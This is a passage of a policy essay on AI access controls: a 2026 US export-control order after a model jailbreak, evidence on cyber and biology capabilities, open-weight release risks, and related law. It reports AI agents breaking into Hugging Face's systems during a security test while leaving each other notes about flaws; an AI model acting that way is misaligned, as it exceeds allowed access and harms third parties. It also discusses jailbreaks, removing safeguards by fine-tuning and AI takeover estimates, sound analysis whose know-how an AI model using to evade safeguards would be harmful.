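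The administration's account was very different. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated the jailbreak and that officials then asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused, leaving export controls as a last resort. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official blaming the company's "recklessness".

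Some people suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the June order. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it as a "supply-chain risk". After the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the blacklisting. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' comparable models. This was a good reason to want the evidence of danger published, though it doesn't show that the danger was invented. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

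### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that these were over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Their foreign employees could also use the model. Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, remained unavailable.

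Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable's users around the world got it back the next day. DW lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them;
- work with the government on protocols for these and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised officials early access to major new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research.

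Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming, which made the models slightly less useful. Yet Anthropic's tests had found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the one demonstration of an exploit.

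The order also affected other companies. On 26 June a second developer, at the government's request, released new models first to a small group of partners and told officials who the partners were. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary system (S&P Global, 2026). Participation is hardly voluntary if a company that declines risks losing its product overnight. Kessler also admitted that other departments had not formally reviewed the order (S&P Global, 2026).

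### Is using a hosted model an export?

Export controls traditionally apply when something such as a machine, a blueprint or a file leaves the country. A user in Toronto who asks Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model. The Commerce Department treated this use as an export, and lawyers disagree about whether it had the authority to do that.

The department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Nvidia had received such letters about sales to China. The letter to Anthropic cited a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on exports to the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's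 *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that using that regulation for a worldwide rule on every foreigner was unprecedented.

For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relied on the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country counts as an export to that person's home country. The rule fits the model's weights best, because anyone who has them can run the model. But ordinary users never see the weights, so a restriction limited to weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign engineers, including some who might be needed to fix the jailbreak.

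Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that letting someone use a model doesn't "release" its technology. In a 2016 rule, the bureau said that potential access to a technology is not a release. It also treated the use of software over the internet as outside export control in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export control to remote use. The bill suggests that the department lacked this power, though legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm existing powers.

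The first of the government's two possible replies is that a rival can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities from its answers, so using the model begins to look like receiving the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters that the rules on deemed exports exclude finished software programs, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from them to the source code. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because distillation can copy a general ability useful for thousands of tasks.

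Rozenshtein suggests the other reply, that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and working attack code might qualify. This is the government's best argument, but it would support a ban on sending such code abroad much better than a ban on foreigners asking Fable to translate a letter. To justify the broader ban, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block attack code while allowing harmless requests, which the company disputed.

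No judge has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Ron Fouchier's dispute over the bird flu paper ended in much the same way, with access restored and the principle undecided. Governments may therefore never have to defend a doubtful restriction if they lift it quickly enough.

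### How good is the evidence of danger?

The evidence that AI models have dangerous cybersecurity capabilities is now very strong. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview completed expert-level security tasks more than 70% of the time, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). The institute later asked two OpenAI models to break into a simulated company network that was well protected and had no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published by the institute on 1 December 2026, reports that both models broke in unaided in every completed run, and that both did original security research in the process. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model that summer, had never broken in.

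The institute switched off the models' safeguards for the test. No defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The result therefore shows what a criminal could do with a stolen or thoroughly jailbroken copy against a company that isn't monitoring its network, not what a member of the public can do with the filtered version. It still makes the filters very important, because a skilled human team would cost far more than $168.

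Vetting users does not stop a model from causing harm on its own. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a security test. They had left each other notes on a message board about the flaws they found. No malicious user was involved, so identity checks would not have prevented the break-in.

The evidence in biology is less clear. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little experience attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five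 individual tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on written and computer-based biology problems. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts also tried. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

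Together, the studies suggest that models were much better at giving beginners knowledge than at giving them practical laboratory skills. But both studies tested models from 2025, and the strongest models have improved enormously since, so the laboratory trial is weak evidence that today's models are safe. Neither study measured how much models help trained biologists, who already have the practical skills. Filters on dangerous biology seem justified for the general public, but there is little basis for deciding how many legitimate researchers they should be allowed to delay.

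Outsiders know least about the restrictions in cryptography. In early December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The companies replied on 5 December with *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They had found weaknesses and told the government, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not announce a pause, but they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

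Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Among outsiders, the engineers who would design replacements lose the most from the secrecy, and they can't yet judge whether it is necessary. A short delay for repairs is easy to defend, but if the delay becomes indefinite, the public will have to trust two companies and an intelligence agency.

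### Would the June order pass the limitation test?

The United States hasn't ratified the ICESCR, so nobody could have challenged the June order under the covenant's limitation test. But a government that has ratified it may well want similar powers, and the order shows what could go wrong.

The aim was legitimate, because keeping attack tools from hostile intelligence services protects hospitals and power stations as well as armies. The legal basis was much weaker. A company reading the executive order of 2 June would have concluded that it needed no licence, and a user could not have foreseen that asking a question counted as an export. A private letter based on a new reading of the rules would probably fail the test for this reason alone.

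A restriction must also be able to achieve its aim. If Anthropic's tests were right, a foreign spy who lost access to Fable on 12 June could have got the same help from another public model the same day. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with other tools, and here it seems to have been close to zero. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Kessler told Congress that the government makes its own assessments, but the public has not seen the assessment behind the order.

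In the government's favour, officials did not have two weeks of test results on the first evening, and a narrow jailbreak might have been the first sign of a worse one. Ten days earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to the public. A brief suspension for everyone, under a clear emergency law, would have been defensible while experts investigated.

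Excluding people by nationality is much harder to defend. It would have blocked a Canadian paralegal and a British hospital, but not an American criminal or a spy using a stolen American account. It also excluded foreign engineers who could have helped with the repair. On 26 June the government let foreign employees of trusted American companies use Mythos 5, and so conceded that nationality was a poor guide to danger. Yet a foreign hospital still couldn't use Fable, which had more safeguards than Mythos 5.

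A rule based on use, such as the new classifier, treats the Canadian and the American alike and leaves most of the model's capabilities available to both. But it can block legitimate requests that look like attacks, which mostly affects security defenders and virologists. Identity checks can help them, because a supplier that knows an applicant runs a hospital's security can allow requests it would refuse from a stranger. However, these checks can't establish what people intend, and they exclude anyone who lacks the required documents, a recognised employer or the money for a paid plan.

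The least restrictive arrangement is probably to apply filters to everybody and check identity only for people who need the blocked functions. Both companies already work roughly this way. Since a less restrictive method was in use before 12 June, a court applying the test would want to know why the government didn't ask for a better filter first. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak, that would be a serious answer, but it would support suspending the model rather than restricting access by nationality.

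### What does opioid control suggest?

Like governments that restrict morphine, AI developers and regulators won't hear from most of the people they wrongly exclude unless they look for them.

AI companies could publish their criteria for access in enough detail that applicants can predict the result. OpenAI names the factors it considers, which is more than many companies do, but doesn't say how much each one counts. Several companies could also accept the same check, modeled on India's single approval for institutions that stock morphine. A hospital with a qualified security officer could then pass one check instead of applying to each company.

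Unmet need for access also has to be measured, which the International Narcotics Control Board doesn't do for morphine. OpenAI's figures on completed requests are a start, but they cover how the model responds rather than who lacks access. A developer could publish how many applicants it rejects, by country and type of organisation, and how often its filters block work that a reviewer later judges harmless. An outside body would still have to estimate how many hospitals or laboratories need access but never applied.

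Rejected applicants should be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the first decision. OpenAI's overview of Daybreak tells approved users to contact support if a filter blocks defensive work, but it describes no appeal for rejected applicants. Reviewers would need to keep some reasons secret, since a full explanation could teach an impostor how to pass, but they could still tell a clinic whether the problem was its paperwork, its security or its proposed use.

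AI companies have reason to be stricter than opioid suppliers about whom they give access, because one misused account might damage systems that millions of people depend on, while a stolen bottle of morphine can kill several people. But AI companies can also monitor approved users and withdraw access within minutes, which no pharmacist can do. Five American states kept OxyContin sales down with a form that made prescriptions easier to trace. Good records may similarly let a developer admit more people, although users with confidential data will reasonably object to having their requests stored.

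Restrictions should also have review dates, because the danger they address can change quickly. An emergency order could lapse after two weeks unless the government published its reasons for renewing it. A developer could set a date to reconsider each blocked function. In June 2026 Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards. Once attackers can get such a model elsewhere, denying a hospital access to the hosted version protects hardly anyone and leaves the hospital easier to attack.

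## Should the weights of highly capable models be published?

A hospital that fails every developer's vetting can still download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. Nobody will ask its nationality or block its requests. An extortionist can do the same, because a developer has no way to publish weights for hospitals alone. Publishing therefore gives everyone access, including people who don't yet have a use for the model.

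### What people gain from open weights

In *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, Maor (2026) attributes the growing use of open-weight models to lower costs, data privacy and greater control. Users pay for computers but usually owe the developer nothing, and companies that host the same model compete on price. A clinic that runs its own copy doesn't have to send patient records to anyone, whereas Anthropic keeps data from its most restricted model for 30 days. Maor adds that many organisations adopt open models without dealing with the risks. For example, running a model locally does little for patients' privacy if the clinic leaves its server unprotected.

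Developers in poorer countries also want to modify the models they use. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026), a study for the American think tank Carnegie Endowment, explains African developers' choices by affordability, access and agency. Many have turned to Chinese models because the leading American companies mostly sell hosted access. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, people have published more than 150,000 modified versions of Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Google's models come second with 83,000.

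Munga's best example is Sunflower, a Ugandan model that works in several languages. Its developer built it on Qwen 3 but used Gemma, an open-weight family from Google, for newer work. The smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train as Qwen 3, needed less compute to run and could fit on a phone. They could learn speech as well as text, which matters where many people can't read. Munga concludes that African developers choose Chinese models for what they offer, not because they are Chinese.

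The study relies on cases like this one, and a count of modified versions doesn't measure how many people use them. Still, Sunflower is good evidence that open weights let people build tools that a foreign supplier probably wouldn't have built for them. It is much weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models, since the developer moved towards a smaller model and a translation tool for farmers doesn't need dangerous capabilities.

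Open weights also protect users from being cut off, because nobody can recall a downloaded model. The day after the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and promised access without borders, according to Lawfare. A day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Qwen. The danger is that nobody can take a model back from a criminal who has downloaded it.

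That protection covers only the version a user already has. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's release of free models with the telecoms company Huawei's strategy abroad, and warns that China gives away the weights to sell the services around them. China might also stop publishing weights. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, but also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two. If China stopped publishing, a ministry that relies on Qwen would keep its copy but might need another supplier for a newer model.

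Independent researchers also benefit from published weights, which let them retrain a model however they like, study it without its refusals, or examine its internal workings as it produces an answer. Hosted access seldom allows any of this. It is less certain how much researchers need the very largest models. In a discussion of the essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, one commenter found little sign that safety researchers had used the full versions of DeepSeek's R1 and V3, two large Chinese models, though they had used much smaller ones. The essay's author expected them to use larger models as the tools improved.

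### What a developer can't take back

Once other people have copies of a model's weights, the developer can't correct mistakes in those copies or stop anyone from fine-tuning away the safeguards. Özcan and colleagues point out that even harmless-looking fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, and that standard tests may not reveal the damage.

A developer also cannot rely on the licence to prevent misuse. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly adapted the models for military purposes anyway. A licence works against a company with assets to lose but does not stop a ransomware gang.

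Some open models have few safeguards to remove. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the model helped develop exploits and carry out attacks without pushback.

In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and that this should not be mistaken for evidence of safety. That slightly overstates the point, because years without a catastrophe are some evidence about the safety of the models available then, though very poor evidence about models with new capabilities.

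### Can testing and filtering make a release safe?

Since people can remove a model's refusals, some researchers have tried to keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

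The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology but no worse on unrelated subjects. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained them on biothreat-related text. The protection lasted for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments), more than ten times as long as with earlier methods that tried to remove knowledge after training. But when the researchers gave a filtered model the missing information, as a search engine might, the model could use it.

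This is the best evidence so far that a developer can publish a model's weights while withholding dangerous knowledge. But it comes from a small model, and a larger one may be able to infer the missing knowledge from general biology. Anthropic tried a similar filter in 2025 and reported a smaller effect, a 33% drop in accuracy on questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, measured relative to random guessing. OpenAI's attempt with its open-weight gpt-oss had little apparent effect. Filtering also removes knowledge that a vaccine researcher would want. The researcher could restore it by fine-tuning, but so could an attacker with enough data and patience.

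Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes the tests. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model to solve hacking challenges in a programming environment. The resulting models did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss slightly raised the level of biological ability available to the public. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to publish the weights.

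Few criminals could match OpenAI's skill or computing budget, so the test gives a reasonable upper estimate of what they could get the model to do on the day of release. It can't cover methods that people invent later and use on the same weights. OpenAI was also judging its own product. Even so, a developer learns something about the risks of open release by attacking its model before publishing it, and almost nothing by only checking whether the model refuses.

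### Working out the marginal risk

OpenAI's comparison with other open models was a test of marginal risk, the extra harm that a release causes. For a model more capable than any open model, the estimate of marginal risk depends on how soon someone else will publish an equally capable one.

The latest measurement for cybersecurity, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. For AI abilities in general, AISI estimates a lag of four to eight months, using outside data.

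OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in hosted form on 3 September 2026, and the model broke into AISI's hardest simulated network. If the lag for cybersecurity holds, an open model of similar ability will appear between early January and early April 2027. It may take longer, because Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models at writing exploits in the joint government test, although it did better than any earlier open model. The test used 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%.

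Defenders can do a lot in four months. Anthropic's Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. But a flaw remains dangerous until someone writes, tests and installs a fix, and a hospital may have to wait weeks before it can take a scanner out of service. According to The Decoder, AISI has warned that the shrinking lag leaves defenders less time to fix flaws.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing Astra's weights would lead to 20 extra successful attacks on hospitals in the first month. Suppose also that each month of repairs reduces the number of extra attacks per month by three, whether or not OpenAI publishes the weights, because defenders already have hosted access to the model.

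| Month after publication | Extra attacks that month | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 17 | 37 |
| 3 | 14 | 51 |
| 4 | 11 | 62 |
| 5 | 8 | 70 |
| 6 | 5 | 75 |
| 7 | 2 | 77 |

If a foreign developer will publish an equivalent model four months after OpenAI does, OpenAI's release adds 62 attacks, because those from the fifth month on would happen anyway. With a lag of seven months, it adds 77. If an equivalent model is already online, it adds none. Most of the harm comes early, before defenders have repaired much, so the prospect that someone else will publish soon is a weaker excuse than it sounds.

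Publishing would also help some defenders, such as the clinic that couldn't pass OpenAI's vetting. Suppose that once the weights are public, repairs reduce the monthly number of attacks by five each month instead of three. Publishing then leads to 20, 15, 10 and 5 extra attacks in the first four months, a total of 50, and none after that. If OpenAI had waited, the foreign release would have led to 8 attacks in the fifth month and 3 in the sixth, since repairs would then go faster. Publishing early avoids those 11, so the net increase is 39. Defenders' access considerably strengthens the case for publishing but doesn't settle it.

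Biological attacks are harder to defend against than software attacks. Vaccines and better screening of DNA orders take years, not the short time needed to patch software, so in the same example the monthly number of attacks might stay at 20. The release would then add 80 attacks with a four-month lag and 140 with a seven-month lag, and the total would keep rising until another developer published.

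Judging releases by their marginal risk can be misleading when every developer does it. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each looks harmless, but ten of them may together increase the risk by more than anyone would have approved. A developer that publishes because a rival is about to publish may also give that rival a reason to hurry, or techniques to copy.

But the argument is sound once an equal model is available. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese and wants the United States to develop safer ones. An American model no more capable than Kimi K3, trained on filtered data, would add little danger and might replace something worse. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, reports a related argument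 that these and other companies made in July 2026, warning that restrictions would drive more users to Chinese systems. Several of these companies sell open models or the chips that run them, and their argument has little bearing on a model well ahead of every open rival.

### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written just after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, is a rare attempt to quantify both sides of the question. It considers open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, and compares publishing them with a world where such models are only available hosted, behind good safeguards.

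The estimate starts from Covid-19, which killed around 30 million people. The author thinks publication would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic on that scale by "somewhat more than 0.1%", and puts the expected toll at about 100,000 deaths a year. This toll is an average over possible years, most with no deaths and a few with an enormous number.

At $1 million to $10 million per life, including wider economic damage, this comes to between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. To offset this, open release would have to raise world output by about 0.1% to 1% more than hosted release of the same model would. The author doubts it would.

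These figures are not quite consistent. An extra annual chance of exactly 0.1% of a pandemic that kills 30 million people gives an expected 30,000 deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require a chance of about 0.33%, or pandemics deadlier than Covid-19. Either is possible, and an engineered virus could be worse than a natural one, but the total depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody has measured.

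That probability depends first on how many people would try. A commenter pointed out that terrorists already have cheap ways to kill many people and rarely use them. The author agreed that this lowers the risk but thought a few moderately competent attempts would justify such a small figure. The author also worried that one well-publicised attack could inspire others. Another commenter thought 0.1% was too low.

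The answer also depends on how much a model helps. Models from mid-2025 gave novices no clear overall advantage in the randomised laboratory trial. If models of that kind raised the chance by 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the expected toll would fall tenfold, and so would the economic gain needed to balance it. Models have improved enormously since then, which makes a higher figure more plausible. The comparison with a world of well-guarded hosted models is also out of date, because a new release now has to be compared with the open models that people have already downloaded.

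Little is known about the economic effects of open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 study suggesting that open-source software would add about 2.2% to countries' output in the long run, but they found hardly any research on open-weight models. A gain of 0.1% from open weights doesn't seem absurd next to that figure. However, much of the benefit would come from small or older models that can't help anyone make a weapon, and that part of the benefit is no reason to publish a model that can.

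Despite these numbers, the author thinks publishing such models would probably do more good than harm, because open weights help outside researchers study how to keep AI under human control and also make the public more aware of the danger. The author puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, so even a small reduction in that chance could outweigh 100,000 deaths a year. A reader who thinks takeover is much less likely, or who doubts that outside researchers need the largest models, should reach the opposite conclusion from the same estimate of deaths. The author doesn't campaign for publication and calls it "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. The people who might die in a pandemic would not have agreed to the trade-off, which is a serious objection even if the arithmetic is right.

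The author thinks publication would probably become harmful once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half or copy themselves and survive without human help. Until then, the author argues, developers should filter out virology data and press for better screening of DNA orders. The author guesses that filtering would divide the risk by two or three. On the essay's figures, that would save an expected 50,000 to 67,000 lives a year, so a company that published a highly capable model without trying filtering would have little excuse.

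### Openness in proportion to safety

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system instead of a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A developer may release more of a model as it shows that the release is safe, and withholds the rest while there is a credible threat of misuse. They want AI safety institutes to set the risk thresholds and testing methods. They also recommend "safety cases", in which a developer makes precise claims about a model, gives evidence for each and explains how the evidence supports the conclusion.

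A useful safety case for open weights would have to assume that someone will remove all of the model's refusals. The developer might claim that the model adds little to what an untrained person can do with existing tools, and support this with results from worst-case fine-tuning and data filtering, and a comparison with models already online. An institute could repeat the fine-tuning itself.

The proposal's great weakness is that someone has to enforce it. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for such releases and considered formal international certification too slow. They describe how, in 2025, Anthropic treated Opus 4 as potentially dangerous while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that did better on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure the ability to help make weapons, so the two models may not have been equally hazardous. But one company's restraint can't keep a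 capability out of circulation if a less careful company develops it next.

Delaying publication could partly replace the tiers. A developer might host a model first, give defenders several months to use it, and publish the weights once an independent test shows that an equal model is already available or that the main flaws have been repaired. Users who want independence would still get it later. Delay helps much less with biological capabilities, so for those the developer would have to filter the training data or withhold the weights.

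### Are weights protected speech?

An American law requiring permission before publication would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that Snuffle's source code was expressive enough to count as protected speech. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled first and let Bernstein post his work, as Lawfare recounts. The opinion has no legal force, though other courts have cited it widely.

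In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court sided with a law professor who wanted to put encryption code on a website. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

Model weights are harder to treat as speech than source code is. A programmer can read Snuffle and learn how it works, but nobody can read a hundred billion numbers that way, and the person who publishes them usually wants others to run the model. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models are nevertheless "pure speech", because developers make them out of human expression, and that courts should apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict them. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the free-speech objection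 "quite weak" in discussing SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The second view seems stronger for a rule aimed at what a model can do, but the first would be much more persuasive if a government banned a model because of the political opinions in its output.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats the question as unsettled but proposes that any licensing system for weights include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court's usual standard for such protections comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that censored films. A censor must decide quickly, go to court to keep a ban in force, and prove that the film is unprotected. Under similar rules, a licensing office for weights could have a fixed number of weeks to test a model, after which it would have to convince a judge to block publication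 or let the developer publish.

This would also meet much of the Covenant's limitation test. The judge would need to see classified or dangerous evidence in private, and a deadline of a few weeks may be too short to test a very capable model. But the review has to happen before publication, because published weights can't be recalled.

### What export controls can still reach

US export rules generally don't apply to published technology and software, and even the short-lived 2025 diffusion rule exempted published weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

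Governments could limit the misuse of open models by regulating the computing services that run them. The largest open models need specialised hardware, so many users rent it from a cloud company or buy access from a host. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. A host can filter requests to an open model just as Anthropic filters requests to Fable. The US government could require American hosts to do this, whoever made the model, and an attacker would then have to find a foreign host or enough chips of their own. This would hinder a small gang more than a foreign intelligence service, and it would not affect the use of models small enough to run on a laptop.

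The government could also impose sanctions on a foreign developer or restrict its purchases of American technology. This might slow the developer's next model, but the weights it had already published would remain available. Just Security, an American law and policy site, argues that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed when people all over the world adapt and share models. The example of the hospital attacks suggests that extra time has some value if defenders use it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) goes further by recommending that the government abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims, while keeping a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread.

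Some US officials suggested in 2026 that they would restrict Chinese open models because they suspected Chinese developers of distilling American models. Tech Policy Press published a reply that opposed any ban but also opposed exempting open models from rules on reducing risk. That position is probably right. A ban on downloading would mostly affect companies and universities that obey the law, whereas a duty to test applies to the developer before anyone has a copy. The duty is harder to enforce against Chinese developers than American ones, but a developer that wants American or European customers has a reason to comply.

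### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model. A developer is exempt from these duties if it publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use under a free and open-source licence. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

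The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not the weights are open. Özcan and colleagues explain that, because nobody can monitor every copy of an open model, the EU's voluntary code of practice encourages developers of these models to concentrate on safeguards before release and to warn the people who build on their work. They worry that closed models might face rigorous scrutiny while equally capable open ones get very little. The Act doesn't allow this above the threshold, but regulators could still let it happen.

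The threshold is going out of date. DeepSeek-V3, a very capable open model from late 2024, took only about a third of 10²⁵ calculations to train. If the number of calculations needed for a given ability halves every 8.4 months, as estimated, an ability that needed 10²⁵ when the Act came into force in August 2024 would need about a tenth as many by December 2026. The European Commission can designate models below the threshold as systemic risks on other grounds, and it may need to do so more often.

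The AI Act also covers few of the people who modify models. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the new training uses more than a third as much computing power as the original training. Removing the safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. Criminal law still applies to whatever that person does next, but the Act in effect relies on the original developer to foresee it.

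### Are open weights like generic medicines?

Campaigners for open models can draw several arguments from the history of HIV drugs. Generic competition cut the price of treatment from more than $10,000 a year to $35, and companies that host the same open model compete in much the same way. Indian manufacturers combined three drugs in one pill, which the original companies had little reason to do. Ugandan developers have similarly adapted models to languages that few American companies serve. A country that can make its own copy is also harder to pressure.

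One advantage of open weights over a compulsory licence is that people can use them without the developer's help. Manufacturers that tried to make mRNA vaccines without the original company's help fell years behind, because the patent didn't contain the know-how. Weights contain the results of training, so a competent engineer with enough chips can run the model as soon as it has downloaded.

But a compulsory licence covers one known product. A regulator has already approved the medicine, and checks that the generic version works the same way. The licence names who may make the drug and usually for which market. If a factory produces bad pills, the regulator can close it. Published weights can also be used in ways nobody approved, and people can alter them to do what the developer tried to prevent. No authority can inspect every use and altered version, or withdraw permission to use the weights.

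HIV pills and AI models also differ in who bears the harm. A bad pill mainly injures the patient who takes it, while someone who misuses a hazardous model injures people who never chose to use AI and who gain nothing from its low price.

The comparison therefore holds well for models without hazardous capabilities, which include most of those that African developers use. Morphine is a better comparison for the most capable models. It has been out of patent for generations and costs very little to make, but governments require a permit for every international shipment. A product can be both generic and controlled, because competition between suppliers lowers the price and a separate rule limits who may buy it.

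A developer could license its weights to several hosting companies in different countries, much as the Medicines Patent Pool licenses drugs to competing manufacturers. Each host would have to keep the filters on and the weights secure. A hospital could then choose between suppliers, and no single government could cut off all of them. This would give users less freedom than open weights, because the hosts would still see their requests and researchers couldn't modify the model at will. Each additional host would also be another place to steal the weights from, and one theft would permanently undo the arrangement.

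## What computing power are developing countries owed?

Running a model takes chips, whether a hospital downloads it or a company hosts it. Most of those chips are in the United States, which also restricts who else may buy the best ones. A poor country may therefore be able to get a model's weights for free but have very few chips to run them on.

### Where are the chips?

The most recent figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. That leaves roughly 18% for the rest of the world, including Europe, Japan, the Gulf states and every developing country except China.

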